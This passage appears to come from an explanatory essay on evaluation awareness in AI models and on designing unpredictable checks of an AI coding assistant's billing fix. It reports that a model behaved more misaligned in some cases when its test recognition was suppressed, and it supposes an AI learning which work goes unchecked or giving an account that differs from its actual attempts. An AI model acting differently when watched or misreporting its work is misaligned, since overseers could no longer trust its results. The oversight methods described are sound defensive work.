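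A model can recognize a test even if the test was kept out of its training. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic found that the model's internal recognition of test scenarios grew during training and influenced some of its behaviour. When researchers suppressed this recognition, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, though the model still seemed at least as aligned as earlier models.

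Some models write that they think they are being tested, but a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it doesn't suspect one. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* asks how far we can trust the other 80 percent of results when a model mentions being tested in 20 percent. Staged tests are easier to recognize as tests than checks on real work, so it would help to check explanations of ordinary tasks and to choose which ones to check only after the AI has finished.

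### Checking the billing fix during the task

The programmer can use these ideas without building a new AI. When the billing AI finishes, she saves its change and its explanation so that it can't revise either. Her colleague finishes writing his ten questions about invoice dates only after she has done this. She records her predictions before anyone runs the code.

Her colleague then draws a random number to decide whether to check more deeply. In one case out of ten, he reads the record of the AI's attempts, compares it with the AI's account, and runs the AI again without the test dates. He makes the draw after the message is final, so the AI can't tell from the task whether a deep check will follow. He can check risky changes more often, but every change needs some chance of a deep check, because otherwise the AI could learn which kinds of work nobody examines.

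The team keeps the questions, predictions and results out of the AI's memory and out of any data that goes to its developer. The AI can still learn something if it is allowed to resubmit after a rejection. If a false fix passes a new set of questions 20 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. A person should take over the bug after one or two rejections.

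All this takes a lot of time. Suppose the team accepts 100 changes a month, the programmer and her colleague each spend ten minutes per change on the questions, and each deep check takes two hours. The questions take about 33 hours a month and the ten deep checks take 20. The total is about a third of one person's working time, so the AI has to save more than about 32 minutes per change to be worth using.

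The team would need ten months to complete 100 deep checks, and the AI's developer might replace the model before then. Testing for a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Fifty teams that use the same model could instead each do 100 checks and share the results, as long as they check in the same way.

Withholding the results also prevents the developer from fixing the faults the team finds. The team could report only the overall failure rate. The developer could still use that rate to choose between models, but could not train one to answer the particular questions. If a fault is too dangerous to leave in place, the team should report it in full and stop counting that check as independent evidence about the next model.
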